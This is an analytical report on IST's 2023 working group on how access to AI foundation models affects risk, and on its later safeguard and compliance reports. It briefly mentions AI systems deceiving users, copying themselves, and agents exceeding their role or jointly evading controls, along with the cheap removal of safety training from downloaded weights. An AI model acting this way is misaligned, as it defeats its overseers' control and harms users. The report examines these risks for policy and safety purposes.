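# Zoë Brammer and the IST working group on access to AI foundation models

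## How the working group was formed in 2023 and who took part

In 2023 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit think tank based in California, asked a group of AI developers, researchers and practitioners to help it study how access to an AI model affects the risk that the model poses. The group met in private over about six months. Zoë Brammer, who then worked at IST, wrote up the results in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, which IST published on 13 December 2023. The paper lists fifteen contributors by name, while other members stayed anonymous.

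### IST and Zoë Brammer

A small group of national security professionals and Californian entrepreneurs started the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) around 2016 as Technology for Global Security. It took its present name in July 2020. IST's announcement of the change, *We Are Shedding Our Startup Skin* (2020), describes how staff asked partners in industry, government and civil society what they most needed from the organisation. The partners wanted more "trusted venues" for discussion, and experts other than those who always get invited. The closed working group of 2023 fits that request well. Philip Reiner, co-founder and chief executive, was previously Senior Director for South Asia on President Obama's National Security Council staff, according to IST's profile *Philip Reiner*. IST now divides its work between cybersecurity, strategic stability and artificial intelligence.

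Brammer came to the project from cybersecurity policy. She studied international relations and economics at Clark University, and her Tech Policy Press author page, *Zoë Brammer*, lists her interests as ransomware, cryptocurrency and the effect of digital systems on democracy. Dark Reading's author page, *Zoë Brammer*, describes her as lead researcher for IST's Ransomware Task Force and manager of its projects on open source AI and open source software security. Her last post at IST was Senior Associate for Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies. IST's profile, *Zoë Brammer*, now lists her as an alum who worked as a researcher, process facilitator and project manager. She seems to have moved to Google DeepMind, since she, Vora and colleagues write "we at Google DeepMind" in their essay on role-playing games for AI governance in *Science 2030*.

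### Weights, APIs and the dispute over open models

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Brammer uses a stricter definition, from a paper led by Elizabeth Seger, one of the fifteen contributors. Under this definition, a foundation model performs well "across a broad domain of cognitive tasks", often as well as a human or better. The group therefore studied the most capable models, and its judgements may not apply to smaller ones.

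A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that contain what it has learned and determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, the developer gives it an input, compares its output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The architecture is the separate design that determines how the numbers combine. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture, the code for running the model and a suitable computer can use it without the developer's help or knowledge.

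Most users never hold a model's weights. They use the model through a product such as a chatbot, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers and receive only the output. The developer can then monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut off users. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to summarise patient notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to remove its refusals. A developer who offers fine-tuning through an API can set rules for it, but cannot control how users fine-tune a copy they have downloaded, or recall that copy.

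By mid-2023, people were arguing loudly about this difference. In February, Meta had begun taking requests from researchers for access to its LLaMA model, deciding each case individually. A week later, someone leaked the weights online, and modified versions spread quickly. In July, Meta and Microsoft released Llama 2 as a download for research and commercial use. Meta called it open source, but Brammer points out that its licence put conditions on the largest companies and forbade developers to train other models on it. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake". Some employees of those two companies thought fully open access was dangerous.

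The US government took up the question that autumn, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order instructed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. In its request for public comment the following February, NTIA observed that developers and others can fine-tune open models "using widely available computing". The request also cited Brammer's report from the working group, published about two months earlier, according to a footnote in the reply from SIIA (2024), a software industry association.

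### How the consultation ran

The project began around June 2023, six months before the report was published on 13 December. Llama 2 and the executive order came out while the group was working. Brammer kept revising until shortly before publication, and one of her footnotes cites a Washington Post article of 8 December on the European Union's AI Act.

Brammer writes that IST staff read the existing research, interviewed experts, sent a survey to people at leading AI labs, think tanks, governments and academic institutions, and held a series of closed-door meetings with the working group. IST's release post, *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023), and its project page for *How Does Access Impact Risk?* don't list governments among the survey's recipients. The omission may be only an abbreviation, but it leaves some doubt about how far officials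 took part. In every account, the meetings were for developers, researchers and practitioners.

There is no public calendar of the work, but its parts depend on one another in a fairly clear order. The staff needed a list of risks and a scale of access before they could combine them in a table. All four inputs fed the list of risks. For the scale, Brammer started from published work, chiefly a paper by Irene Solaiman on ways to release generative models, and added what members told her. The early meetings seem to have mattered most at this stage. In the release post, Brammer recalled that they showed that the usual framing of models as open or closed was "not representative of the technical reality", because a developer can release some components of a model and withhold others. The scale therefore has seven levels instead of two.

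Members then debated and refined the table, which Brammer calls a matrix, over many rounds, both live and between meetings. Reiner and Steve Kelly, IST's chief trust officer, advised Brammer on the drafting. IST later described the meetings as "an informal series of iterative working sessions" in *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST's AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024). Nothing in IST's description suggests formal voting or a fixed procedure for scoring risks.

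This matters because some of the ratings rest on the members' opinions. Brammer says that where research or data did not exist, she relied on "the collective judgment of experts in our working group", and she said she would mark those places and give reasons. That was sensible for such a new technology, but readers who want to know how far to trust such a judgement have to ask who made it and how.

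Brammer's account of her method does not give the size of the working group or the number of meetings and interviews. It identifies the kinds of people to whom IST sent the survey, but does not include the questions or the number of responses. The release post and the project page do not supply these details either. *Tech security group examines risks from increased access to AI foundation models* (Mitchell, 2023), a trade press article, is no more specific. It describes a six-month effort with "extensive outreach" to industry, academia and research labs. When Brammer reports that "many working group experts" held some view, readers therefore cannot tell what share of the group she means.

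### Who paid for it

Brammer thanks only one funder, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy concerned with the use of AI and data science for social problems. It is less clear when the money arrived. Brammer writes in her acknowledgments that it allowed IST "to continue this project" within its Applied Trust and Safety program, which suggests that the work had begun without it. But IST wrote in the announcement of 12 February 2024, two months after the report appeared, that it had launched the effort with the foundation's support. The announcement does not include the amount.

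Philanthropic funding is a point in the project's favour, since every large AI company had a commercial interest in the answer. The acknowledgments contain no sign of company money for this project. IST as a whole has a wider range of donors, including foundations, other organisations, government bodies and individuals. IST announced renewed support from the foundation in March 2025, which suggests that the foundation liked the result.

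### The fifteen named contributors

Brammer is the report's sole author. The title page and acknowledgments both list the fifteen contributors without their employers. The table includes only affiliations stated in IST documents from 2023, and there is just one. The right-hand column lists any other mentions of a contributor in the report or the release post.

| Contributor | Affiliation stated in 2023 | Other appearance in IST's documents of 2023 |
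|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre | | |
| Markus Anderljung | | First author of a paper on frontier AI regulation that Brammer cites |
| Chloe Autio | IST (adjunct adviser) | Quoted in the release post |
| Ramsay Brown | | |
| Chris Byrd | | |
| Gaia Dempsey | | |
| David Evan Harris | | Quoted in the release post as a working group member |
| Vaishnavi J. | | |
| Landon Klein | | |
| Sébastien Krier | | |
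| Jeffrey Ladish | | Quoted in the release post as a working group member |
| Nathan Lambert | | |
| Aviv Ovadya | | Co-author of a 2019 paper on release practices that Brammer cites |
| Elizabeth Seger | | First author of a paper on open-sourcing foundation models, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Brammer cites |
| Deger Turan | | |

Later biographies don't reliably show where these people worked in 2023. Foresight Institute's undated profile *Séb Krier* lists him as Frontier Policy Development Lead at Google DeepMind, after earlier posts at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Centre and the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. It doesn't show whether he had joined DeepMind when the group met, so he could count as an employee of a leading lab or belong under academia or independent policy work. Seger's affiliation is a little clearer because the Centre for the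 Governance of AI published her paper in September 2023, in the middle of the consultation, though it may not have employed her.

IST described the contributors as coming from academia, industry and civil society. That may well be accurate, but IST's documents do not show which sector each of the fifteen named contributors came from, or how many came from each.

At least one of the fifteen, Autio, had a standing tie to IST, which ran the consultation. IST disclosed this in its release post, where it introduced her as a "report contributor and IST adjunct advisor", and there is nothing improper in an adviser contributing to a report. But she also praised the matrix in that post for its "necessary level of nuance", and her praise should count for less than an outsider's.

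Anderljung, Ovadya and Seger also influenced the report through their publications. Brammer took the definition of a foundation model and much of the account of its components from Seger's paper. She cites Anderljung's when she discusses abilities that developers had not foreseen. She draws on Ovadya's, written with Jess Whittlestone, for her caveat that a scale of access leaves out other things that may affect risk, such as the timing of a release. Brammer presents existing research and the working group's insights as two sources for her scale, but they came partly from the same people, which is hard to avoid in a field this small.

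It is also uncertain whether all fifteen attended the meetings, since some may only have commented on a draft. In the release post, IST credits them with "contributions and peer review". The acknowledgments on the project page refer to "each working group member or external reviewer", but the report itself does not distinguish between the two. In the release, IST individually identifies only Harris and Ladish as working group members.

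### The members who stayed anonymous

Brammer writes that "not everyone in the working group could choose to be named openly". The phrase "could choose" suggests that someone else, perhaps an employer, decided for some members. IST doesn't explain why these members couldn't be named or say how many there were. The release post mentions "many more" contributors and members who could not be openly named, so the fifteen people who are named may be a minority of those involved.

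Anonymity lets employees of an AI company speak more freely about the dangers of its release policy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the balance of the group. That balance mattered a good deal in 2023, when Meta and Stability AI were giving model weights away while OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping theirs and offering access through APIs. IST says that representatives of leading labs took part, but doesn't name the labs. Brammer's summary mentions these four companies, along with Google DeepMind and Inflection AI, as developers that had released models, not as participants. The acknowledgments could have been the same whether the group was evenly divided or had several people from the closed labs and none from Meta.

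Some of the unnamed people Brammer thanks "helped to inspire the initial effort". IST has not said who they were or what they thought about open models at the time.

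## What the December 2023 report concluded and how it reported agreement

Brammer concluded that AI models become riskier as developers give outsiders more access to them, though not evenly and not for every kind of risk. She based this on 42 ratings, covering six categories of risk at each of seven levels of access. Most of the ratings fit her short summary of the findings, but some don't, and some are much better supported than others.

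### The seven levels of access

The scale starts with a model that nobody outside the developer can use and ends with one that anyone can copy whole.

- **Level 0, fully closed:** outsiders have no access to any part of the model.
- **Level 1, paper publication:** the developer publishes a technical paper, which may explain how it trained the model.
- **Level 2, query API access:** outsiders can use the model through an API but see only its output.
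- **Level 3, modular API access:** the model stays on the developer's servers, but outsiders can also examine some components or learn about its training.
- **Level 4, gated downloadable access:** people can download the model after they register or apply.
- **Level 5, non-gated downloadable access:** anyone can download the model, though the developer holds some components back.
- **Level 6, fully open access:** anyone can download every component.

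Much of this scale comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Her six levels were fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Brammer kept the fully closed and fully open levels, gave the technical paper its own level, and divided downloadable models by whether the developer screens the people who ask for them. Solaiman had treated this screening, or gating, as a separate choice that a developer can also make for hosted models. Brammer also dropped staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps and studies the effects in between. She mentions it only as an illustration under Level 3, describing how OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months in 2019.

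The new scale has no clear place for fine-tuning through an API. Solaiman noted that developers can add this option, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) observed that AI companies often let customers use it. But Brammer describes Level 3 as having controls that stop users from fine-tuning. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers offers more access than Level 3 and less than Level 4, so it is hard to say which ratings apply.

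### Six risks and 42 ratings

The first of the six categories, a race to the bottom, is competition that pushes AI labs to cut corners on safety. Malicious use covers fraud, disinformation, surveillance of dissidents, attacks on infrastructure and help for hostile states. Capability overhang is the report's term for model abilities that developers did not foresee. Compliance failure happens when nobody can enforce the safeguards, terms of use and laws that apply to a model. "Human out of the loop" refers to AI systems deciding and acting without human verification or oversight, and includes systems that copy or improve themselves. The last category, reinforcing bias, covers models whose design or training data lead them to entrench existing prejudice and inequality.

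Brammer rated each risk on a five-step scale from low to high. The table follows her written explanations.

| Risk | 0: Fully closed | 1: Paper | 2: Query API | 3: Modular API | 4: Gated download | 5: Non-gated download | 6: Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
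| Capability overhang | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

One cell in the table is uncertain because Brammer first rates compliance failure as medium for both kinds of download, then writes two sentences later that it rises to medium-high without gating. The table uses the second rating because it is more specific. In the press coverage, Nihill's *Open access to AI foundational models poses various security and compliance risks* reported malicious use at Level 3 as low-medium, one step below the rating in Brammer's text.

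Brammer labels the ends of the five-step scale "relatively" low and high in her key, but does not define the steps by probability or size of harm. Readers can therefore compare ratings within a row more safely than between rows, because a "high" for bias and a "high" for malicious use may not be equally bad.

The most consistent change in the table comes between Levels 3 and 4, when people can download the model. The rating rises in five of the six rows, and by three steps for capability overhang. The ratings for compliance failure and human out of the loop don't change before that point, so for those two risks the table largely returns to the old division between closed and open models. Ratings rise at Level 4 because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model that people run on their own machines. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise says that nobody can recall the open-weight models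 of its own time and that users can bypass their safeguards. In a 2026 analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes that releasing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Brammer also labelled each category by where the risk comes from. Upstream risk comes from how a developer builds a model, and downstream risk from what users do with it. She called the race to the bottom, capability overhang and bias upstream, malicious use downstream, and the remaining two both. She meant the labels to help people who design rules or safeguards see whose behaviour they need to change. In her account, upstream risk usually builds up because a developer fails to act, while downstream risk usually requires a user to act. The upstream label fits capability overhang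 poorly, because she explains its rise at Levels 4 to 6 mainly by users who fine-tune the model, which is a downstream cause by her own definition.

### Capability overhang, level by level

In this row, Brammer considers how likely an unforeseen ability is to appear, how much it could contribute to other harms, and whether the developer would find it and deal with it in time.

Brammer rates the risk of unexpected abilities as low for fully closed models because the developer can find and manage such abilities privately. But the working group concluded that outsiders discover most of them, after a model has been released or leaked. A closed model may therefore have abilities that nobody knows about, and Brammer writes elsewhere that unknowns amplify risk. The low rating makes sense only if an undiscovered ability does little harm while the model stays closed. Brammer doesn't state this assumption,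 though it is plausible.

Publishing a paper raises the rating to low-medium. Brammer thinks outside researchers are unlikely to discover an overhang by reading a paper, but she gives the higher rating because the developer cannot control how others use the information. That seems to be a worry more about people copying the model than about its unforeseen abilities.

The rating falls back to low at both API levels because the developer can monitor how people use the model, restrict their inputs and cut off their access. This is in tension with the paper that Brammer cites for her examples of overhang. In it, Anderljung and colleagues describe users who found that models perform much better when asked to reason step by step. They also describe a user who found a nonsense word that made GPT-3 malfunction, years after OpenAI first offered the model through an API. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's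 chief executive, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. Surprises are evidently common at the API levels, but the low rating is defensible if it measures the harm that follows a discovery and if developers monitor their models well, a condition Brammer states.

The rating rises to medium-high when users can download the model, because they can then fine-tune it and pool their work, and the developer may never learn what they find. Gating does not change this rating, although it lowers the ratings for a race to the bottom, compliance failure and human out of the loop by one step each. Fully open models are rated high, because more people can alter them and nobody can revoke their access.

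### Where the summary departs from the ratings

Brammer's executive summary names four risks that "all increase" with access: malicious use, compliance failure, human out of the loop and capability overhang. The ratings for the first three never fall as access increases. The rating for capability overhang ends much higher than it starts, but publishing a paper is rated riskier than opening an API, the reverse of what the summary would lead a reader to expect.

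The summary accurately says that the risk of reinforcing bias "fluctuates", but it leaves out the most interesting result, which is that a fully open model gets a lower risk rating than a fully closed model or one behind either kind of API. Outsiders can examine an open model and find its biases. Brammer thinks this advantage is largely offset because the developer cannot find the people who still run the old, biased version, so the rating is no lower than medium. The result still favours openness and deserved a line in the summary.

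The biggest jump in the table is also in the bias row, from low for a paper to high for a query API. Brammer argues that a hosted chatbot can spread its biases to millions of users. That argument is about popularity, since an API with a dozen users would give the same access. She then says downloadable models are less risky because fewer people have the hardware to run them, whereas in the overhang row she says fully open models are riskier because more people work on them. Both could be true if overhang risk depends on how many people can alter the model and bias risk depends on how many rely on its output, but she doesn't make that distinction.

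The rating for a race to the bottom depends on Brammer's explicit assumption that the winner takes all, so a widely adopted model gains market share and future profits at its competitors' expense. If so, every powerful model that anyone can download raises the standard that other labs must beat, and they may hurry. She gives no separate rating for a market in which several models succeed, where the pressure would presumably be weaker. She also writes that an "all-out race" among the leading labs was already under way, even though she counts OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies building closed models. The row therefore seems to measure how much a release helps rivals catch up rather than how hard the labs are racing.

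### Research, judgement and members' own papers

In the pages that explain the 42 ratings, Brammer cites five sources: a glossary entry on jailbreaking, an article from a consultancy's research institute, a Reuters story about ChatGPT's user numbers, an article in favour of open-source AI, and one experiment. Her earlier chapters cite far more research, but mostly to describe the levels of access and the kinds of risk. She nearly always derives the ratings from those descriptions by argument rather than from cited evidence.

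The experiment comes from *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), which found that people who hold the weights of Meta's Llama 2 can remove its safety training at little cost. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the report's fifteen named contributors, co-wrote the paper, though Brammer's footnote names only the first author. She uses the finding to support the high rating for malicious use of fully open models (Level 6). But Meta released Llama 2 as a download under a licence with restrictions, so by her definitions it seems to belong at Level 4 or 5, which she rates one step lower. The finding is good evidence that safety training doesn't restrain someone who has the weights, but that is already true at Level 5, so it gives little reason to rate Level 6 higher.

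For two of the six rows, which contain 14 of the 42 ratings, Brammer wrote that she relied on the group. On capability overhang, she combined limited research with "the consensus of our working group". On human out of the loop, she wrote that no known study had identified such outcomes and that the ratings were the group's "best estimate". She had cited tests in which models deceived their users or called other software without a human involved, but apparently did not count these as outcomes.

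The rows on compliance failure and a race to the bottom have neither a footnote nor a notice of this kind in that part of the report. Some of the reasoning hardly needs either, since a developer cannot enforce its rules on a copy it cannot see. But Brammer had promised to mark where she relied on members' judgement, and here a reader cannot tell whether members debated the ratings at length or IST staff worked them out. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) later proposed a matrix of access styles and user groups, and asked researchers to test what each style enables each group to do.

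Brammer's footnote applies a test of human-level performance to foundation models in general, but the contributor's paper from which she took this strict definition, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), applies it only to "highly capable" ones. Seger and colleagues were mainly worried about future models, and thought that those of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. Brammer illustrates her levels with models such as GPT-2, BLOOM and Mistral 7B, which fell far short of the footnote's test. It is therefore unclear whether a "high" rating describes the open models of 2023 or their successors.

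Brammer makes a smaller slip in describing Level 1, writing that publishing a model's "optimal parameters" would make a pre-trained model more capable. Seger and colleagues use "hyperparameters" in the corresponding sentence, meaning settings people choose, such as how fast a model learns. A model's parameters are, roughly, its weights, so a developer that published them would be making the model available to download.

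### How the report presents agreement and dissent

Brammer thanks members for their "willingness to engage in honest and healthy debate", but doesn't say what they debated. The report records no vote, no minority view and no objection attributed to a member, even anonymously. The only sign of dissent is a statement in the acknowledgments that "each working group member does not necessarily endorse everything written in this report". The report's project page extends this disclaimer to external reviewers.

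Such disclaimers are common and don't prove that anyone disagreed. Seger and colleagues included a similar one, citing the size of their group, and Markus Anderljung and Aviv Ovadya both co-wrote that paper and contributed to IST's report. Still, IST's disclaimer makes the word "consensus" hard to interpret. It could mean that every member accepted the overhang ratings, that most did, or that nobody objected strongly enough to stop them. IST was less careful in its launch statement, where its chief trust officer, Steve Kelly, spoke of "the working group's conclusions" without noting that members might not share them.

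The same statement quotes three contributors, none of whom raises an objection. Chloe Autio praises the matrix, David Evan Harris urges governments to act quickly, and Ladish warns that nobody knows how capable or dangerous models will be in a year. Ladish's warning is perhaps the closest to a reservation, since it suggests that fixed ratings could quickly become outdated.

Brammer's history of the subject describes a disagreement between two camps, one in favour of wide access and one worried about it. She gives the views of Meta's chief AI scientist, employees of Google and OpenAI, and politicians, but doesn't place any member of the working group in either camp. She credits "many working group experts" with the fairly uncontroversial observation that people borrow arguments about AI from older debates about open-source software.

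A contributor had already co-written a paper with a better way to report disagreement. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) separates four sources of disagreement about release: how much people value openness, how large they think the risks are, whether they expect restrictions to work, and whether they think more advanced systems will make restrictions necessary later. Two members could agree that a fully open model carries a high risk of misuse, while one wants to restrict such models and the other thinks restriction is futile. A matrix of risk ratings cannot record that difference, which may well have been the one that mattered most to policymakers.

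The report also makes more cautious recommendations than some of its contributors had. Seger and colleagues argued that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, "at least not initially". Brammer recommends no such limit and calls in general terms for technical mechanisms and policy interventions. Members may have been unable to agree on anything stronger, but it is at least as likely that IST was saving its recommendations for later, since Brammer left the choice of mechanisms to the project's next phase.

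### What the matrix leaves out

Brammer excluded benefits from the matrix because the project aimed to reduce harm. She separately discusses benefits such as faster science, closer scrutiny of models and more competition, but gives two reasons why they should not be decisive. The first is that most benefits need time and effort from users, labs and regulators, whereas one person or a small group can sometimes do serious harm with few new resources. The second is that developers could secure some of the same benefits through more controlled forms of access. Seger and colleagues make the second argument at much greater length.

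This choice also affected the list of risks. Solaiman puts the concentration of power in a few rich companies first among the considerations before a release, and Ovadya and Whittlestone count it among the risks of restricting access. Brammer treats it as a monopoly that openness might prevent, so it appears as a benefit of openness and not as a risk in the table. A seventh row for concentrated power would probably have run from high to low, making the table look less one-sided.

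Brammer calls her scale "necessarily reductive" and acknowledges that it ignores the timing of a release and most limits on who receives a model. Ovadya and Whittlestone had suggested options such as waiting until defences are ready, waiting until someone else has published the same technology, or sharing a model only within a trusted research community. In the matrix, a model that anyone can download on the day its training ends gets the same ratings as one released two years later, when better models are widely available. Brammer asks whether people could have obtained the same knowledge elsewhere, but only about technical papers. Applied to open models, that question became the objection about marginal risk. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that making a component available does not ensure that people can use it.

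The last omission the report states is the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, which Brammer left to a separate IST project. This balance matters to the malicious use row because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help people repair them as well as exploit them. Seger and colleagues, by contrast, expected the balance to shift towards attackers as open models became more capable, since attackers can disable safeguards quickly, while researchers need time to find and fix flaws and cannot make users install the corrected version.

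## How the group and its reports changed from 2024

In January 2024, a month after publishing Brammer's report, IST opened a second phase of the project with a working group meeting. Having considered how access affects risk, the group turned to what developers and governments could do about the risks. Three more reports followed, one on malicious use in June 2024 and two on compliance failure in December 2024 and March 2025. Over the same period, nearly all the contributors named in 2023 disappeared from the acknowledgments, and access gradually stopped being the main subject.

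### Upstream and downstream safeguards

Louie Kangeter, an AI policy associate at IST, wrote the June report, *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction* (2024), and listed Brammer among its contributors. He writes that members agreed at the January meeting to apply the labels "upstream" and "downstream" to safeguards as well as risks. Upstream safeguards change how a developer builds and trains a model. Downstream safeguards apply to its release, fine-tuning by outsiders, the products that companies build on it, or its users. A safeguard can have a different label from the risk it reduces. For example, malicious use is a downstream risk, but a developer can reduce it upstream by testing the model for dangerous abilities before release.

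Members also saw a legal use for the labels. Under existing liability law, someone harmed by an openly released model might have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. Members thought focusing on upstream risks could help identify foreseeable harms and so clarify what care a developer owes.

Brammer labelled "human out of the loop" both an upstream and a downstream risk, but Kangeter gives it as an example of a downstream risk. Brammer's label seems better, because the category includes models that deceive users without instruction or copy themselves, and this behaviour surely depends partly on training. The change probably does little harm in practice, since Kangeter allows upstream safeguards against downstream risks.

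### The seven stages

Kangeter then divided the life of an AI system into seven stages, so that policymakers could apply each safeguard at the stage where it would work best. The table gives one of the proposed safeguards against malicious use for each stage.

| Stage | What happens | A proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preprocessing | The developer gathers and cleans training data | Large labs disclose where their data came from |
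| Model architecture | The developer designs the model's structure | Leading labs meet security standards that protect models from theft |
| Model training and evaluation | The developer trains and tests the model | Testers look for ways to misuse the model, known as red teaming |
| Model deployment | The developer makes the model available for use | The developer monitors use for signs of intrusion or misuse |
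| Model application | Companies build products on the model | Humans oversee high-risk uses |
| User interaction | Designers create the interface for users | Prosecutors charge people who commit crimes with AI under existing laws |
| Ongoing monitoring and maintenance | The developer tracks problems and updates the model | People can report suspected misuse in confidence |

The stages work better for technical safeguards than for policies. Kangeter lists legal protection for whistleblowers under three stages in almost the same words, which suggests that the stage hardly matters for that proposal.

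### Why open models need earlier safeguards

For open models, Kangeter favours safeguards during development because the developer has little control afterwards. He gives an example from May 2024, when OpenAI reported that groups based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models to write social media comments and invent account holders. OpenAI could find and stop these users because its models ran on its own servers. If the groups had downloaded an open model, its developer could not have cut them off. Kangeter therefore recommends that developers of open models choose training data responsibly, red-team the model before release, and be transparent about how they built it.

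This is a good reason to act early, but early safeguards may still fail. Suppose testers find that a model writes convincing scam emails, and the developer trains it to refuse. The BadLlama experiment had already shown that people with a model's weights can remove such training cheaply. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should last longer, because a user would have to add the missing knowledge back. If neither method is enough, the developer can still withhold the weights.

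Kangeter's evidence of malicious use covers fraud, political manipulation, human rights abuses, attacks on infrastructure and conflict between states. Some of the cases are striking, such as that of a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's finance chief. The cases are good evidence that people misuse AI, but much weaker evidence that open models make misuse worse, because few of them bear on access. The OpenAI case involved hosted models, while others involved facial recognition in China and an autonomous drone in Libya, neither of which is a foundation model.

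### The two compliance reports

Mariami Tkeshelashvili, an IST researcher who came to lead the working group, and Tiffany Saade then took up compliance failure, another of Brammer's six risks. For *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* (2024), they studied 11 failures in other industries, conducted over 20 expert interviews and convened two closed-door discussions. They divided the failures into three overlapping types:

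- **Institutional failures** happen when leaders do not build a culture or structure that supports compliance. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for example, had no board of directors.
- **Procedural failures** happen when an organisation's procedures and training do not match its policies. The authors' examples include the Chernobyl disaster.
- **Performance failures** happen when an employee does not follow a process or an automated system malfunctions. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

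In an interview for IST's newsletter, *Q&A* (2024), Tkeshelashvili said some of the older cases were well documented and widely known, while the newer ones helped to draw parallels with current technology. These are sensible reasons for choosing illustrations, but every case is a failure. Without companies that faced similar pressures and avoided disaster, the study cannot establish which safeguards prevent it.

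The CrowdStrike case did raise the subject of access again. Microsoft lets trusted outside companies run software deep inside Windows, so one company's mistake could disable the whole computer. Apple's macOS does not allow this, which limits customisation. The comparison concerns access to operating systems and has little to do with who can obtain a model's weights.

The meaning of compliance failure changed too. Tkeshelashvili and Saade begin by defining it as being unable or unwilling to follow existing safety rules, checks and laws, and they attribute this definition to the 2023 report. Brammer's executive summary names the risk without defining it, and the later report's footnote cites her report's web page without a page number, so neither confirms the attribution. The definition has a different emphasis from her ratings. It covers anyone who is supposed to follow the rules, including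 the developer, while her ratings depend on whether a developer can enforce its rules on a model's users.

Later in the same report, the authors propose their own, broader definition, which covers failure to follow laws, government guidance, international norms, technical standards, voluntary commitments or an organisation's own policies. A lab that broke a confidential internal policy would count as failing to comply, even if no outsider could use its model.

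The second report, *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 2* (2025), contains 39 strategies for avoiding such failures, 22 technical and 17 policy-oriented, grouped by Kangeter's seven stages. The 19 strategies in the first three stages are for "builders", who develop models. The other 20 are for both builders and "users", meaning organisations that deploy or use AI. They include publishing a model's known limitations, arranging independent reviews, and deciding in advance when to shut a system down.

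The totals for technical and policy strategies depend partly on how each report classifies them. Kangeter had classed human oversight and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) as policy measures, but Tkeshelashvili and Saade class both as technical.

The list does not separate strategies for hosted models from those for downloadable ones, which is a more important weakness given the project's original question. For instance, limits on how many queries a user can send work only while someone controls the server, and a developer cannot shut down copies that other people run.

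The March report also makes a business case for compliance. It cites the consultancy Bain's finding that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled the profit impact of their AI work compared with others. This is a correlation, and better-run companies may simply do well at both responsible AI and profiting from AI. The report also says compliance gives companies an advantage in hiring, but attributes this claim to working group members' "experiences and observations".

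### IST's comments to NIST

The clearest documented use of this work in policymaking is IST's 14 March 2025 response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST had asked for comments on the second draft of its voluntary guidelines for managing the misuse of powerful foundation models. In its response, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), IST drew on the June 2024 report, both compliance reports and a separate report on AI in cybersecurity.

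IST mainly asked NIST to reconsider the lifecycle it had taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's stages overlap and need not happen in order, which IST thought would make it harder to assign a safeguard to a particular stage. IST recommended its own seven stages, which it considered closer to how developers build and deploy AI.

IST also proposed a new "Practice 6.6", under which developers would keep checking how well their defences against misuse work. They would study the misuse they catch, the misuse they initially miss and why safeguards fail, then share the lessons. IST suggested that NIST treat an AI model itself as a possible insider threat, since autonomous agents might exceed their intended role or work together to get around controls.

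The comments alone don't show whether NIST accepted these requests. IST supported its case by citing a working group of 20 people from leading AI labs, industry, academia and civil society. According to the letter, this group took part in the study that led to the two compliance reports. The seven stages, however, came from an earlier report that named only five contributors.

### A nearly new group

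Together, the four reports name 32 contributors, and only Chloe Autio appears in every list. The table compares the lists and their accompanying statements.

| | December 2023 | June 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People named | 15 | 5 | 12 | 14 |
| Of these, contributors in 2023 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that members may not endorse everything | Yes | Yes | No | No |
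| Mentions anonymous members | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The June 2024 list is the least independent of the four. Besides Autio, it names Vaishnavi J., Jeffrey Ladish, Brammer and Tkeshelashvili. Tkeshelashvili was on IST's staff when the report came out, according to the page for the report's launch webinar, *AI Risk Busters* (2024). Brammer had written the previous report for IST, and Autio had been an IST adviser in 2023. Only Vaishnavi J. and Ladish had no known tie to IST beyond the working group. Kangeter also thanks members who could not be named, so the group may have been considerably larger.

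The group's membership changed most between June and December 2024. Ten people appear in both the December and March compliance reports: Autio, Matthew da Mota, Hadassah Drukarch, Avijit Ghosh, Katherine Johnson, Brian Judge, Alexander Reese, Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, Peter Slattery and Akash Wasil. Elena Gurevich and Mahesh Dinkar Nayak appear only in the December report, while Henriette Cramer, Kamya Jagadish, Monica Lopez and Justin Sherman appear only in the March report. IST has not explained why the membership changed. The new subject could be one reason, since compliance calls for different expertise from the release of model weights.

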